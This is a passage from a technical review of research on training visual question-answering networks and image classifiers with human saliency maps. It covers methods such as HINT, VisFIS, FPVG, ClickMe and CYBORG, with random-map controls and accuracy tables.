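A more plausible method pairs each question with a random image and trains the network to give the correct answer a low score for that image. With a high weight on this loss, UpDn reached 55.4% on VQA-CP, well above HINT and SCR, but its accuracy on the held-back questions fell by 10.5 points. Retraining on VQAv2 mostly hides this drop, with accuracy falling by only 2.7 points, because the paired images in VQAv2 weaken the prior that the method inverts.

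These results make it easier to see why random maps could work. On VQA-CP, a network can gain many points from almost any change that makes it less likely to give the usual training answer. Methods that succeed this way may fail elsewhere. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods for reducing bias and found them highly sensitive to the data used for tuning. On GQA-OOD, another question-answering benchmark, five of the seven scored below plain UpDn. One of these was RUBi, a former record holder on VQA-CP, which scored 24.1% compared with UpDn's 44.8%. (They had adapted RUBi to use labels for the bias instead of the question alone.)

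A NeurIPS reviewer of Teney and colleagues' paper wondered whether other out-of-distribution benchmarks had similar problems. Reich and Schultz later tested UpDn on four such benchmarks, including VQA-CP. On each, UpDn gave 1.8 to 2.9 times as many correct answers with bad grounding as with good grounding. They conclude that a model's score on such a test and its grounding can each improve without the other.

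Teney and colleagues recommend holding back training questions, concentrating on "other" questions, tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, and averaging small gains over several runs. They also recommend showing that the effect of an added loss grows with its weight. For future benchmarks, they suggest several kinds and degrees of shift between training and test data, and pairs of examples in which a small change to the image or question should change the answer. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy and using synthetic images, for which the relevant regions are known for every question.

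### "Other" questions in the random-map control

Shrestha and colleagues ran their significance tests on overall accuracy, which includes the yes/no questions that are easy to game. Their appendix also gives accuracy by question type, in per cent:

| Scores used in training | HINT, yes/no | HINT, other | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 41.1 | 47.2 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Human | 65.2 | 47.5 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
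| Inverted | 67.2 | 47.1 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Fixed random | 66.9 | 46.9 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Changing random | 67.1 | 46.9 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

Training with human scores gave the lowest accuracy on yes/no questions and the highest on "other" questions, and the two differences nearly cancel in overall accuracy. For HINT, the advantage on "other" questions is about half a point, which could easily be noise. For SCR, it is 1.6 points over inverted scores and 2.9 over random ones.

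This could mean that relevant regions help a little on the questions where the image matters most. Or the random scores may have disturbed the network more, since SCR's training accuracy fell to about 70% with random scores and 76% with human ones. A stronger disturbance can produce the same pattern. When Teney and colleagues raised the weight of their random-image loss from 5 to 12, accuracy rose on yes/no questions and fell by 1.8 points on "other" questions. But a stronger disturbance doesn't explain the results with inverted scores, which left SCR's training accuracy almost exactly where the human scores did.

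Even at face value, the benefit is small. SCR with human scores beats untuned UpDn by 0.8 points on "other" questions, and the zeroing loss, which uses no maps, beats UpDn by 0.6. When Teney and colleagues trained only on "other" questions, their random-image loss raised accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered it by 2.3 on held-back training questions.

Human maps may also have done no better than random ones because the network's input often lacked what people had marked. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of the GQA training questions they used came with all the relevant visual information. In the rest, the detector had missed or misidentified objects. A map that directs the network to the box around a cow won't help if the box's features describe something else.

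Later researchers have also used controls like this. The gains from VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' method, disappear when the maps are random, and *GazeAct* (2026) compares training robots with real human gaze to training them with artificial gaze targets.

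## 2022–2024: when human maps do raise accuracy

HINT and SCR gained as much accuracy on VQA-CP from random maps as from human ones. Either human maps contain nothing useful to a network, or the two methods fail to use what the maps contain. Ying and colleagues explored the second possibility with VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), which adds four terms to the ordinary task loss.

### The four VisFIS objectives

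VisFIS classes each box as important or unimportant by comparing its human score with a fixed threshold. It can then hide either group by replacing every number in those boxes' feature vectors with −1. Let $x$ be the full input, $x_e$ the same input with only the important boxes visible, and $x_u$ the input with only the unimportant ones visible. $f(x)$ gives the network's probability for each answer, and $y$ is the correct answer.

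The sufficiency objective trains the network to answer from the important boxes alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CrossEnt}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big)$$

For a picture of green bananas in front of a yellow awning, the network receives only the bananas and should still answer "green".

The uncertainty objective covers the reverse case, in which the network receives the awning and the pavement but not the bananas:

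$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Unc}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{Unif},\, f(x_u)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the network's probabilities are from an even spread over all answers. With only two possible answers, it is 0.02 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but 0.83 for 0.95 and 0.05. A network that gets "yellow" from the question stays confident when no bananas are visible, so this term, which HINT lacks, penalises the language prior directly.

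The other two objectives use network importance. Let $\tilde{e}$ be the list of importances, $\tilde{e}_u$ the part of it that belongs to unimportant boxes, and $s$ the list of human scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}} = \lVert \tilde{e}_u \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = -\cos(s, \tilde{e})$$

The invariance objective scales the vector of importances to length 1 and then adds up the absolute values for the unimportant boxes, much like the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The alignment objective rewards importances proportional to the human scores. Shrinking all importances by the same factor changes neither term, so VisFIS doesn't share the weakness of HINT's ranking loss.

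Sufficiency and uncertainty also avoid a more basic problem with training on explanations, which is that gradients may not faithfully describe the network's behaviour. They can change that behaviour regardless, because they act on the answers the network gives when some boxes are missing.

### Accuracy on three datasets

Of the three datasets that Ying and colleagues used, only VQA-HAT has maps from people. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes, and a program supplies exact outlines of the objects that matter for each question. GQA has real photographs, but a program generated its questions from descriptions of the objects in each photograph, so the relevant objects are known for most questions. Ying and colleagues used GQA-101k, a sample of GQA with 101,000 training questions.

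They grouped the questions much as in VQA-CP, but split each group 80/20 instead of keeping it whole. They chose their settings on separate development questions, tested each network on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and counted only "other" questions for VQA-HAT. These choices address most of Teney and colleagues' objections to earlier work.

The table gives UpDn's accuracy in per cent. "Random hiding" is a version of the sufficiency objective that hides a new random set of boxes each time, so it needs no maps.

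| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ID | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA-101k, ID | GQA-101k, OOD | VQA-HAT, ID | VQA-HAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
| HINT objective | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| SCR objective | 71.48 | 37.31 | 51.54 | 31.61 | 37.24 | 28.26 |
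| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

On VQA-HAT, the network trained with the HINT objective scored 1.4 points below the plain network on out-of-distribution questions. The large gain on VQA-CP therefore disappeared on a test that was harder to game, even with human maps.

VisFIS gained 2.5 points on the same questions, and 3.1 and 7.0 on the other two datasets. Its accuracy also rose on familiar data, which would be unexpected if the method only disturbed the language prior. It significantly outperformed the better of the two map-free methods in all six columns.

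The seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI is probably not typical. When Ying and colleagues split that dataset in three other ways, the OOD gain was between 2.4 and 3.4 points. The gain was also smaller for LXMERT, a stronger network, whose accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. HINT did almost as well with LXMERT, reaching 74.6%.

### What the random maps show

With random maps, VisFIS scored below the plain network on all three datasets, whereas HINT and SCR had scored above it on VQA-CP. Ying and colleagues conclude that VisFIS's gain comes from the human content of the maps.

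However, random maps are a harsher test for VisFIS than for HINT. Each random map stays the same throughout training, so the sufficiency objective may hide the bananas every time the question comes up, leaving the network to guess or memorise the answer "green". A loss of accuracy under these conditions shows that bad maps do harm, but it doesn't measure how much good maps help.

Ying and colleagues also gave random maps to one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI, while the other three kept the correct maps:

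| Objective with random maps | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (full VisFIS) | 43.8 |
| Invariance | 44.2 |
| Uncertainty | 41.9 |
| Alignment | 39.6 |
| Sufficiency | 36.7 |

Most of the harm from random maps comes from the sufficiency objective. The invariance objective worked just as well with random maps, so its contribution doesn't seem to depend on which boxes are marked as unimportant. But using random maps in the alignment objective, which like HINT compares network importance with human importance, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

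Random hiding is the fairer comparison for estimating the benefit of the maps. It raises OOD accuracy by 2.3 points on CLEVR-XAI and 0.6 on VQA-HAT without any annotation. VisFIS adds another 4.7 and 1.9 points.

### Which objectives help

Ying and colleagues then trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with each objective alone and with some combinations. In this table, plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones.

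| Objectives added to the task loss | OOD accuracy (%) | Accuracy with only relevant boxes visible (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 48.8 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 45.3 | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 76.9 | 0.16 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 61.2 | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6 | 78.6 | 0.36 |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 41.5 | 77.8 | 0.23 |
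| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 76.7 | 0.23 |

Alignment alone gained 4.8 points, four times as much as the HINT objective on the same data, although both train the network to match human importance. Alignment compares importances by cosine similarity, not by rank as HINT does. The two objectives also measured importance differently in this experiment. Alignment used Expected Gradients for the answer the network gives, which averages gradients over inputs between the real features and a blank. HINT used the plain gradient for the correct answer. No experiment tests these two differences separately.

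With the uncertainty objective alone, accuracy fell to 10.8% when only the relevant boxes were visible. The network had apparently learned to give uncertain answers whenever any boxes were missing, relevant or not. Adding the sufficiency objective corrected this.

VisFIS had the highest accuracy, but its explanations agreed less with the human maps than the plain network's did. So the gain in accuracy can't simply result from explanations matching the human maps more closely.

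### Plausible explanations and correct answers

Ying and colleagues tested whether networks with more plausible (human-looking) explanations are more accurate, as they should be if such explanations are a sign of good reasoning. Across their UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, they found only a weak correlation of 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. They then analyzed about four million individual predictions, accounting for how faithful each explanation was.

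To explain a prediction, they showed the network one box at a time and recorded how strongly each box supported its answer. They then tested the resulting ranking with two standard measures of faithfulness:

$$\text{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{top}})_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{rest}})_{\hat{y}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer, $x_{\text{top}}$ contains only the boxes that the explanation ranks highest, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ contains only the others. A faithful explanation should have low Suff and high Comp. In the most faithful group, keeping only the top boxes lowered the probability of $\hat{y}$ by no more than 0.01, or removing them lowered it by at least 0.40.

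Among highly faithful explanations, the fitted chance of a correct answer rose from 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

This makes sense because a network that faithfully explains its answer by marking the awning did use the awning, so its answer about the bananas is probably wrong. If the explanation is unfaithful, we can't use it to infer what the network relied on or whether its answer is right.

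The pattern was similar on the other datasets and with LXMERT, though weaker in some cases. Ying and colleagues point out that it needn't be causal. For example, a simple scene could make it easier both to find the right object and to answer the question. They conclude that plausibility alone should not count as a measure of good reasoning, though earlier work had often assumed that it could.

VisFIS did not clearly make the explanations more faithful either. Compared with the plain network, the loss of confidence from keeping only the top boxes fell from 35 percentage points to about zero, which is better, but the loss from removing them fell from 48 points to 30, which is worse. Random hiding changed both numbers in the same directions. A network that has practised with missing boxes probably copes better with any missing box, important or not. (Dembinsky and colleagues retested the VisFIS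 objectives on image classifiers in 2026.)

### Do "right reason" measures predict OOD accuracy?

Developers often can't test a network on the unfamiliar data it will later have to process. Measures of good reasoning on familiar data would be useful if they predicted how well the network would do on that unfamiliar data, even if they didn't raise accuracy. Ying and colleagues tried three such measures: accuracy with only the relevant boxes visible, confidence with only the irrelevant boxes visible, and how often the answer stays the same when irrelevant boxes are shown or hidden.

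Ying and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, used it to predict the OOD accuracy of 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different selections of networks. Predictions from ID accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the true OOD accuracy. Adding the three measures lowered this slightly, to 0.852. On their own, the measures gave correlations between 0.02 and 0.33. Results on VQA-HAT were similar, while on GQA adding the measures raised the correlation from 0.859 to 0.875. They still consider the measured properties desirable, but they don't recommend using them to predict generalisation.

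Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion for models that write out their reasoning. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they checked each reasoning step against what object detectors and trackers found in a video. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the share of confirmed claims had a correlation of 0.83 with performance on unfamiliar data. They argue that ordinary accuracy cannot explain this. But on all three benchmarks, ranking the models by confirmed claims gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary accuracy. With only eight models, it is hard to separate the two.

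### FPVG: testing grounding by removing boxes

Averages of Suff and Comp can hide the fact that a network ignores the image. Such a network has a perfect Suff score, because removing boxes never changes its confidence. Its Comp score is bad, but the problem is only visible when both scores are compared for the same question. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, combined the two conditions in one test, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG).

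They run the network three times on each question: with all boxes, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. Human or dataset annotations determine which boxes are relevant. If $\hat{a}$ is the network's answer, the question counts as well grounded when

$$\hat{a}_{\text{all}} = \hat{a}_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_{\text{all}} \neq \hat{a}_{\text{irrel}}$$

A network passes if it answers "green" with the whole picture, "green" with the bananas alone and "yellow" without them. A network that always answers "yellow" meets the first condition but fails the second. A network can also pass with a wrong answer, such as calling a man a "boy", as long as that answer depends on the part of the picture showing the man.

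FPVG tests whether tuning makes answers depend more on the relevant regions, a comparison missing from the HINT paper. On GQA, plain UpDn passed on 25.4% of questions, UpDn with HINT on 26.0% and UpDn with VisFIS on 32.6%. In a separate test with five training runs each, HINT's advantage over plain UpDn was again about half a point, less than the variation between runs. So HINT seems to have had very little effect on grounding here. VisFIS had a clear effect, but part of it may arise because its sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the network on the same kinds of reduced input that FPVG uses.

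The best score, 36.2%, belonged to VLR, a system that follows written rules to look up the answer in a description of the scene.

Reich and colleagues also found that bad grounding reduces accuracy more on unfamiliar data. On well-grounded questions, UpDn gave 1.35 correct answers for every wrong one in the ID test and 0.77 in the OOD test, a fall of 43%. On badly grounded questions, the ratio fell by 61%, from 1.11 to 0.43. VisFIS produced more well-grounded answers, but its ratio for badly grounded answers fell just as steeply.

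FPVG depends on complete annotations. If a question is about the colour of a football player's shirt and the annotation marks only one player, the "irrelevant" boxes still contain teammates in the same shirt. A well-grounded network can then give the same answer from those boxes and fail the test.

### Correcting the input

Human maps can't help when the input lacks what they mark. In Reich and Schultz's *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, the input was complete for only 30% of the GQA training questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution test questions.

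Reich and Schultz also found a problem in how researchers transfer maps to boxes. HINT, SCR and VisFIS score a box by its location, so a box that overlaps the cow counts as relevant even if its features describe a fence. With a common overlap threshold, matching by location marked an average of 5.4 boxes per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had features that described the right object. So on average, more than half of the boxes that the network was trained to use were irrelevant.

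Ordinary feature vectors make it hard to check what a box describes, so Reich and Schultz replaced them with readable ones. Each consists of word vectors for the object's name and attributes, plus its coordinates. Then they corrected the training data in three steps:

1. Where the detector had misidentified a relevant object, they substituted the correct name or attributes from the GQA annotations.
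2. Where it had missed one, they added a new box.
3. They marked a box as relevant only if both its location and its content matched the annotation.

They call the first two steps infusion. Reich and Schultz left the test inputs as the detector had produced them, errors included. They also reported accuracy separately for answerable questions, where the detector had found and correctly described every relevant object. About 42,000 of the 161,000 OOD questions were answerable.

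The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the answerable OOD questions, in per cent:

| Training method | Original input, matching by location | Corrected input, matching by location | Corrected input, matching by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |
| Attention supervision | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |

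HINT was 1.1 points worse than training without maps when it used the original input, but 1.6 points better with corrected input and matching by content. The gain from VisFIS grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

Correcting the input raised accuracy by 6.6 points even without maps, which accounts for most of HINT's improvement between the two conditions. HINT's own contribution is the difference within each column.

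Reich and Schultz did not include a run with random maps, so a small gain like HINT's could still come from a side effect of the extra loss. Comparing the two columns with corrected input is a partial check, because they differ only in how accurately the maps mark the boxes. More accurate marking added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention supervision, but only 0.7 for HINT. This is good evidence that the content of the maps matters for VisFIS and attention supervision.

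The result for attention supervision is surprising because Selvaraju and colleagues and Ying and colleagues had both found it ineffective. The toy model of the bananas suggests an explanation. In that model, attention supervision helped only indirectly, by ensuring that an increase in $v$, the influence of the image, would lower the task loss. This effect disappears if the detector describes the green bananas as yellow and returns when its features are correct.

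Grounding improved along with accuracy. Reich and Schultz measured FPVG on the same questions, again matching by content. Plain UpDn passed on 12.9% of them with the original input and 17.4% with the corrected input. With the corrected input, HINT raised the pass rate to 18.6% and VisFIS raised it to 22.3%.

### Where the correction did not help

The corrected training relies on information that a real system wouldn't have. Someone must list the relevant objects, names and attributes for every training question, and the features must be readable enough to edit. Reich and Schultz present the procedure as a tool for analysis, not a way to build better systems. The procedure also lowered UpDn's accuracy on the full ID test by about a point.

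The correction did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, the dataset with maps from people. Averaged over five runs with corrected input, accuracy on answerable OOD questions was 28.6% without maps, 28.9% with HINT, 28.6% with VisFIS and 26.6% with attention supervision. Individual runs differed from these averages by up to two or three points.

On VQA-HAT, VisFIS passed the FPVG test of grounding on 18.7% of questions, compared with 8.4% without maps, but it did not answer more questions correctly.

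Reich and Schultz couldn't correct this dataset as thoroughly. The image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with about 1,700 in GQA, and include no attributes such as colour. A heat map also doesn't label the object its author had in mind. And many questions require common sense, so it is less clear what information the network needs.

VisFIS had earlier raised OOD accuracy on VQA-HAT from 28.8% to 31.2%, but these experiments did not reproduce the gain, even with uncorrected input. Accuracy was 24.4% without maps and 24.1% with VisFIS. The readable features may be a poor fit for these questions. Still, the evidence that human maps help is much weaker than the evidence that program-generated maps do.

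LXMERT gave mixed results on GQA:

| LXMERT training | Original input | Corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 64.2 | 69.9 |
| HINT | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| VisFIS | 60.9 | 72.7 |

These are again percentages for answerable OOD questions, and the corrected input uses matching by content. HINT lowered accuracy by about two points in both conditions. VisFIS lowered accuracy with the original input and raised it with the corrected one. Reich and Schultz used a smaller version of LXMERT and took the loss weights from Ying and colleagues, who had tuned them on CLEVR-XAI. HINT is sensitive to its loss weight, so better tuning might have avoided some of the drop in accuracy.

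### Why grounding and accuracy come apart

In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz explain why better grounding so often fails to raise test scores. They start from the premise that answering a question about an image requires both using the right part of the image and reasoning correctly about it. If a network takes no shortcuts, then:

$$\text{correct answer} \;\rightarrow\; \text{correct reasoning} \wedge \text{correct grounding}$$

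Better grounding, meaning more reliance on the relevant image regions, need not produce more correct answers if the network's reasoning is poor. For example, a network can rely on the region showing the bananas and still name the wrong colour. But a correct answer should require grounding, so a network that answers correctly without it has found a shortcut.

They derive three conditions that a good OOD test should approximately meet, whichever network takes it:

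- Almost no answers are correct but badly grounded.
- The share of answers that are both correct and well grounded is about equal to accuracy.
- Accuracy is no higher than the share of well-grounded answers.

VQA-CP and the three other OOD tests examined fail all three criteria. On VQA-CP, LXMERT gave 3.5 times as many correct answers with bad grounding as with good grounding. A model can improve its grounding without scoring higher on such a test, so the equal VQA-CP scores of models trained with human and random maps are weak evidence about whether grounding is useful.

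To build a better test, Reich and Schultz took GQA questions whose answer names an object, such as "cat". They kept the question but edited the features of the relevant boxes to describe a dog, and made "dog" the new correct answer. Up to ten substitutions per question gave 156,000 test items, which they call GQA-AUG.

UpDn answered 40% of the original questions correctly but only 16% of the edited ones, while the rule-based VLR answered 81% of the edited ones correctly. When UpDn was trained on corrected input, its accuracy on the edited questions rose to 64%, and fewer than 5% of its correct answers were badly grounded, compared with about 72% on VQA-CP. Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, probably because the original test features still contained the detector's mistakes.

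None of the networks in this experiment trained on importance maps, so the improvement comes from cleaner input alone. HINT and VisFIS might do well on GQA-AUG, but Reich and Schultz did not test them. They also define the task to include grounding, which FPVG can only approximate when annotations are incomplete. They therefore expect real tests only to come close to meeting the three conditions.

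### Region supervision in current models

The gap between accuracy and grounding persists in newer systems. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested vision-language models on progressively weaker or altered images and found that benchmark accuracy often overstates how much the models rely on the relevant image details.

Current models do benefit from being shown where to look. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), adding correct boxes to the input made Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, more accurate on questions about small details, while random boxes made it less accurate. This result is about help at test time, not training on maps.

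In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the training question on Qwen3-VL 8B and similar models. They compared four automatic sources of region labels. For three of them, a model drew a box around the region it selected as relevant. For the fourth, their own method, a program painted over one object at a time with new content and recorded whether two large models became less confident in the correct answer. It kept the regions where both models' confidence dropped.

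They used the labels in three ways: to supervise attention weights, to train the model to reconstruct the region's features before it answers, and to train it to crop the image to the region. They tested each version on four sets of questions.

Labels from the painting method raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons with training on answers alone. The largest gain, from 82.3% to 85.8%, came from attention supervision on new images from the training dataset. Gains on the three other datasets were mostly below one percentage point. Labels from two of the box-drawing models lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. So adding a loss on image regions isn't enough to help these models, and the wrong regions can make them less accurate.

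Jojic and colleagues marked the relevant regions by hand in 50 images and measured how much each source's labels overlapped with their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not train on human maps or random ones. The painting method scored 0.74, and the three box-drawing models scored 0.63, 0.38 and 0.20. With attention supervision, accuracy on the training dataset's held-out images followed the same order. Four sources are too few to establish a trend, and the 50 images included only cases where the painting method had found a label. The labels also differ from human judgement. For counting questions, for example, the painting method sometimes marks the empty background, because painting more objects there changes the count.

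## 2018–2026: image classifiers trained on human saliency

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It can rely on shortcuts in the picture, though not on a language prior, because it receives no question. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, the network can learn to predict "waterbird" from the water instead of the bird. Training it with a map on which people have marked the bird could discourage this.

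Several research groups have found that training on human saliency maps raises accuracy, most of all when training images are scarce or the test images come from a different source. These studies generally lack the control with random maps that refuted HINT's explanation for its gain. The evidence that the human content of the maps matters therefore comes from weaker controls, such as coarser maps or maps generated by a program.

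### ClickMe

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected their maps with an online game called ClickMe. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A player saw a photograph with its category above it and painted over the parts that were most useful for recognising the object. A neural network classified the object from only the painted parts, slightly enlarged. The round ended when the network's answer was correct or after seven seconds, and quick rounds earned more points. Over nearly eight months, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They mostly marked the faces of animals and the fronts and wheels of vehicles.

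Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to mark what helps this particular network instead of what helps people. The 200 most active players won 53.6% of their rounds in both the first and the second half of their play. In a separate experiment, the researchers briefly showed people partly hidden pictures and asked whether each contained an animal. People reached their best performance with 6% of the pixels visible when the researchers used ClickMe maps to choose what to reveal, but needed the whole picture when the maps were of where people look when they have no task.

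The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with an added attention module that multiplies the network's internal features by a learned map. Their loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{R^l}{\lVert R^l \rVert_2} - \frac{A^l}{\lVert A^l \rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $A^l$ is the attention map at layer $l$ and $R^l$ is the ClickMe map at the same resolution. Dividing each map by its length prevents the network from reducing the loss by shrinking its attention everywhere.

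The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column is for networks trained only on photographs with ClickMe maps. The second is for networks trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, about 16% of which have maps.

| Attention target | ClickMe photographs | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.7 |
| Rectangle around each ClickMe map | 41.9 | 72.8 |
| ClickMe map | 50.7 | 73.8 |

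The maps added 4.6 points on the smaller training set and 1.1 on the larger one. This is consistent with maps helping most when images are scarce, but the share of images with maps also differs between the columns.

The rectangles are the closest control here to a random map. They cover roughly the right place but lose the detail. The gain disappeared when they were used, so the extra loss alone doesn't explain the improvement. A stricter test would have used the ClickMe map of a different photograph, which has a similar kind of shape in the wrong place.

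Training on the maps also brought the network's features closer to human maps. Their agreement rose from 64% to 89% of the agreement between two players.

### Harmonised networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to compare 84 image classifiers with people. For each image, they computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, then measured its rank correlation with the human map. They expressed this correlation as a share of the agreement between groups of people.

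Among the most accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement, at 38%. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, with 85.8% on ImageNet, but its agreement was 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks did no better than the average of all ClickMe maps, which is brightest in the centre and the same for every image. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet.

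To raise the agreement, they added a term to the training loss, which they call the neural harmonizer:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \right\rVert_2$$

The network's gradient map is $g$ and the human map is $\phi$. $P_i$ produces a smaller, blurrier version of a map, so the loss compares the two maps at several scales. $z$ subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets everything below average to zero. The loss therefore compares which places stand out in each map, regardless of the gradients' size, and avoids the weakness of HINT's ranking loss. Like HINT, it requires the gradient of a gradient.

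Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet and applied the extra term only to photographs with maps. A Vision Transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people also rose greatly, but its accuracy hardly improved.

To rule out an effect of the training settings, the researchers trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without maps, and both networks matched their published accuracy. The researchers did not run this check on the Vision Transformer, so its gain may not come entirely from the maps.

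The loss directly trains for higher agreement, so a second experiment is more informative. Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important parts of 200 pictures and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. They also gave the pictures to networks. An ordinary Vision Transformer needed to see more of each picture than people did before its answers became accurate. The harmonised one's accuracy followed people's more closely as more was revealed, although the loss did not train it to do so. This is evidence that harmonisation changed what the network can recognise from the marked parts, as well as its gradients.

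### CYBORG and synthetic faces

*CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) uses the task of telling photographs of real faces from faces made by a generator that was not used to make the training images. Unlike in ImageNet, the test images therefore don't resemble the training images.

Boyd and colleagues showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to pick out either the real or the synthetic face and mark the regions that supported their choice. People were right 69.2% of the time, whereas an earlier experiment without marking had found accuracy at chance, so the marking itself seems to have helped. The researchers kept only the marks from correct answers and averaged them into one map per face, which left 1,821 faces for training.

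CYBORG compares these maps with a class activation map (CAM), a simpler relative of Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $f_1, \dots, f_N$, and the final layer has a weight $w_n^{(c)}$ from each one to class $c$. The CAM is the weighted sum:

$$s^{(c)} = \sum_n w_n^{(c)} f_n$$

After scaling both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the loss for one image with correct label $y$ is:

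$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\big\lVert s^{\text{human}} - s^{\text{model}} \big\rVert^2 - \alpha \log p(y)$$

Boyd and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight. They preferred CAM to Grad-CAM because CAM needs no extra gradients during training.

The test set had 100,000 real faces from two new collections and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators, including StyleGAN2, which had also supplied training faces. Boyd and colleagues trained four kinds of network ten times each and report that CYBORG significantly improved detection. Ordinary training didn't match CYBORG even with seven times as many faces. Maps from a face-segmentation program were also less effective than the human ones, which suggests that the regions people chose contain useful information.

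Part of the benefit may have a simpler cause. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, noticed that CYBORG also makes the network's maps narrower. They measured this with entropy, after scaling each map so that its cells sum to 1:

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} s_{ij} \log s_{ij}$$

A map spread evenly over $k$ cells has an entropy of $\log k$. By this measure, an ordinary network's map covered about 38 of its 49 cells, a CYBORG network's about 27 and a human map about 20.

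Piland and colleagues then trained networks to lower the entropy without specifying which image regions they should focus on. This improved detection of faces from unknown generators. Pushing the entropy as low as possible made the networks overfit, but a gentler penalty on $\log H$ worked better. The best results came from combining that penalty with human maps. So a narrower focus helps by itself, and human maps seem to improve detection further.

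### Supervising the wrong class as well

A CAM shows which image regions support one class, but a classifier's decision depends on how the classes' scores compare. In networks of this kind, a class's score is the average of its unscaled CAM plus a constant.

Suppose, for example, that the map for "synthetic" has the values 4, 1 and 1 for a face's eyes, hair and background, and the map for "real" has 4, 1 and 0. If the constants are equal, the network answers "synthetic" only because of the background, since the eyes and hair count equally for both answers. Yet the "synthetic" map is brightest on the eyes, so CYBORG's map loss would be zero if people had marked the eyes.

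Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, address this by using both maps. They were also responding to earlier work in which training made the right class's map misleading without lowering accuracy. Let $h$ be the human map, $t$ the map for the right class and $f$ the map for the wrong one. All three proposed losses keep the classification term and use the mean squared error (MSE) between scaled maps:

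- **Difference:** $\text{MSE}(h,\, t - f)$, where the subtraction comes before scaling.
- **Per-class:** $\text{MSE}(h, t) + \text{MSE}(1 - h, f)$, which pushes the wrong class's map towards the places people left unmarked.
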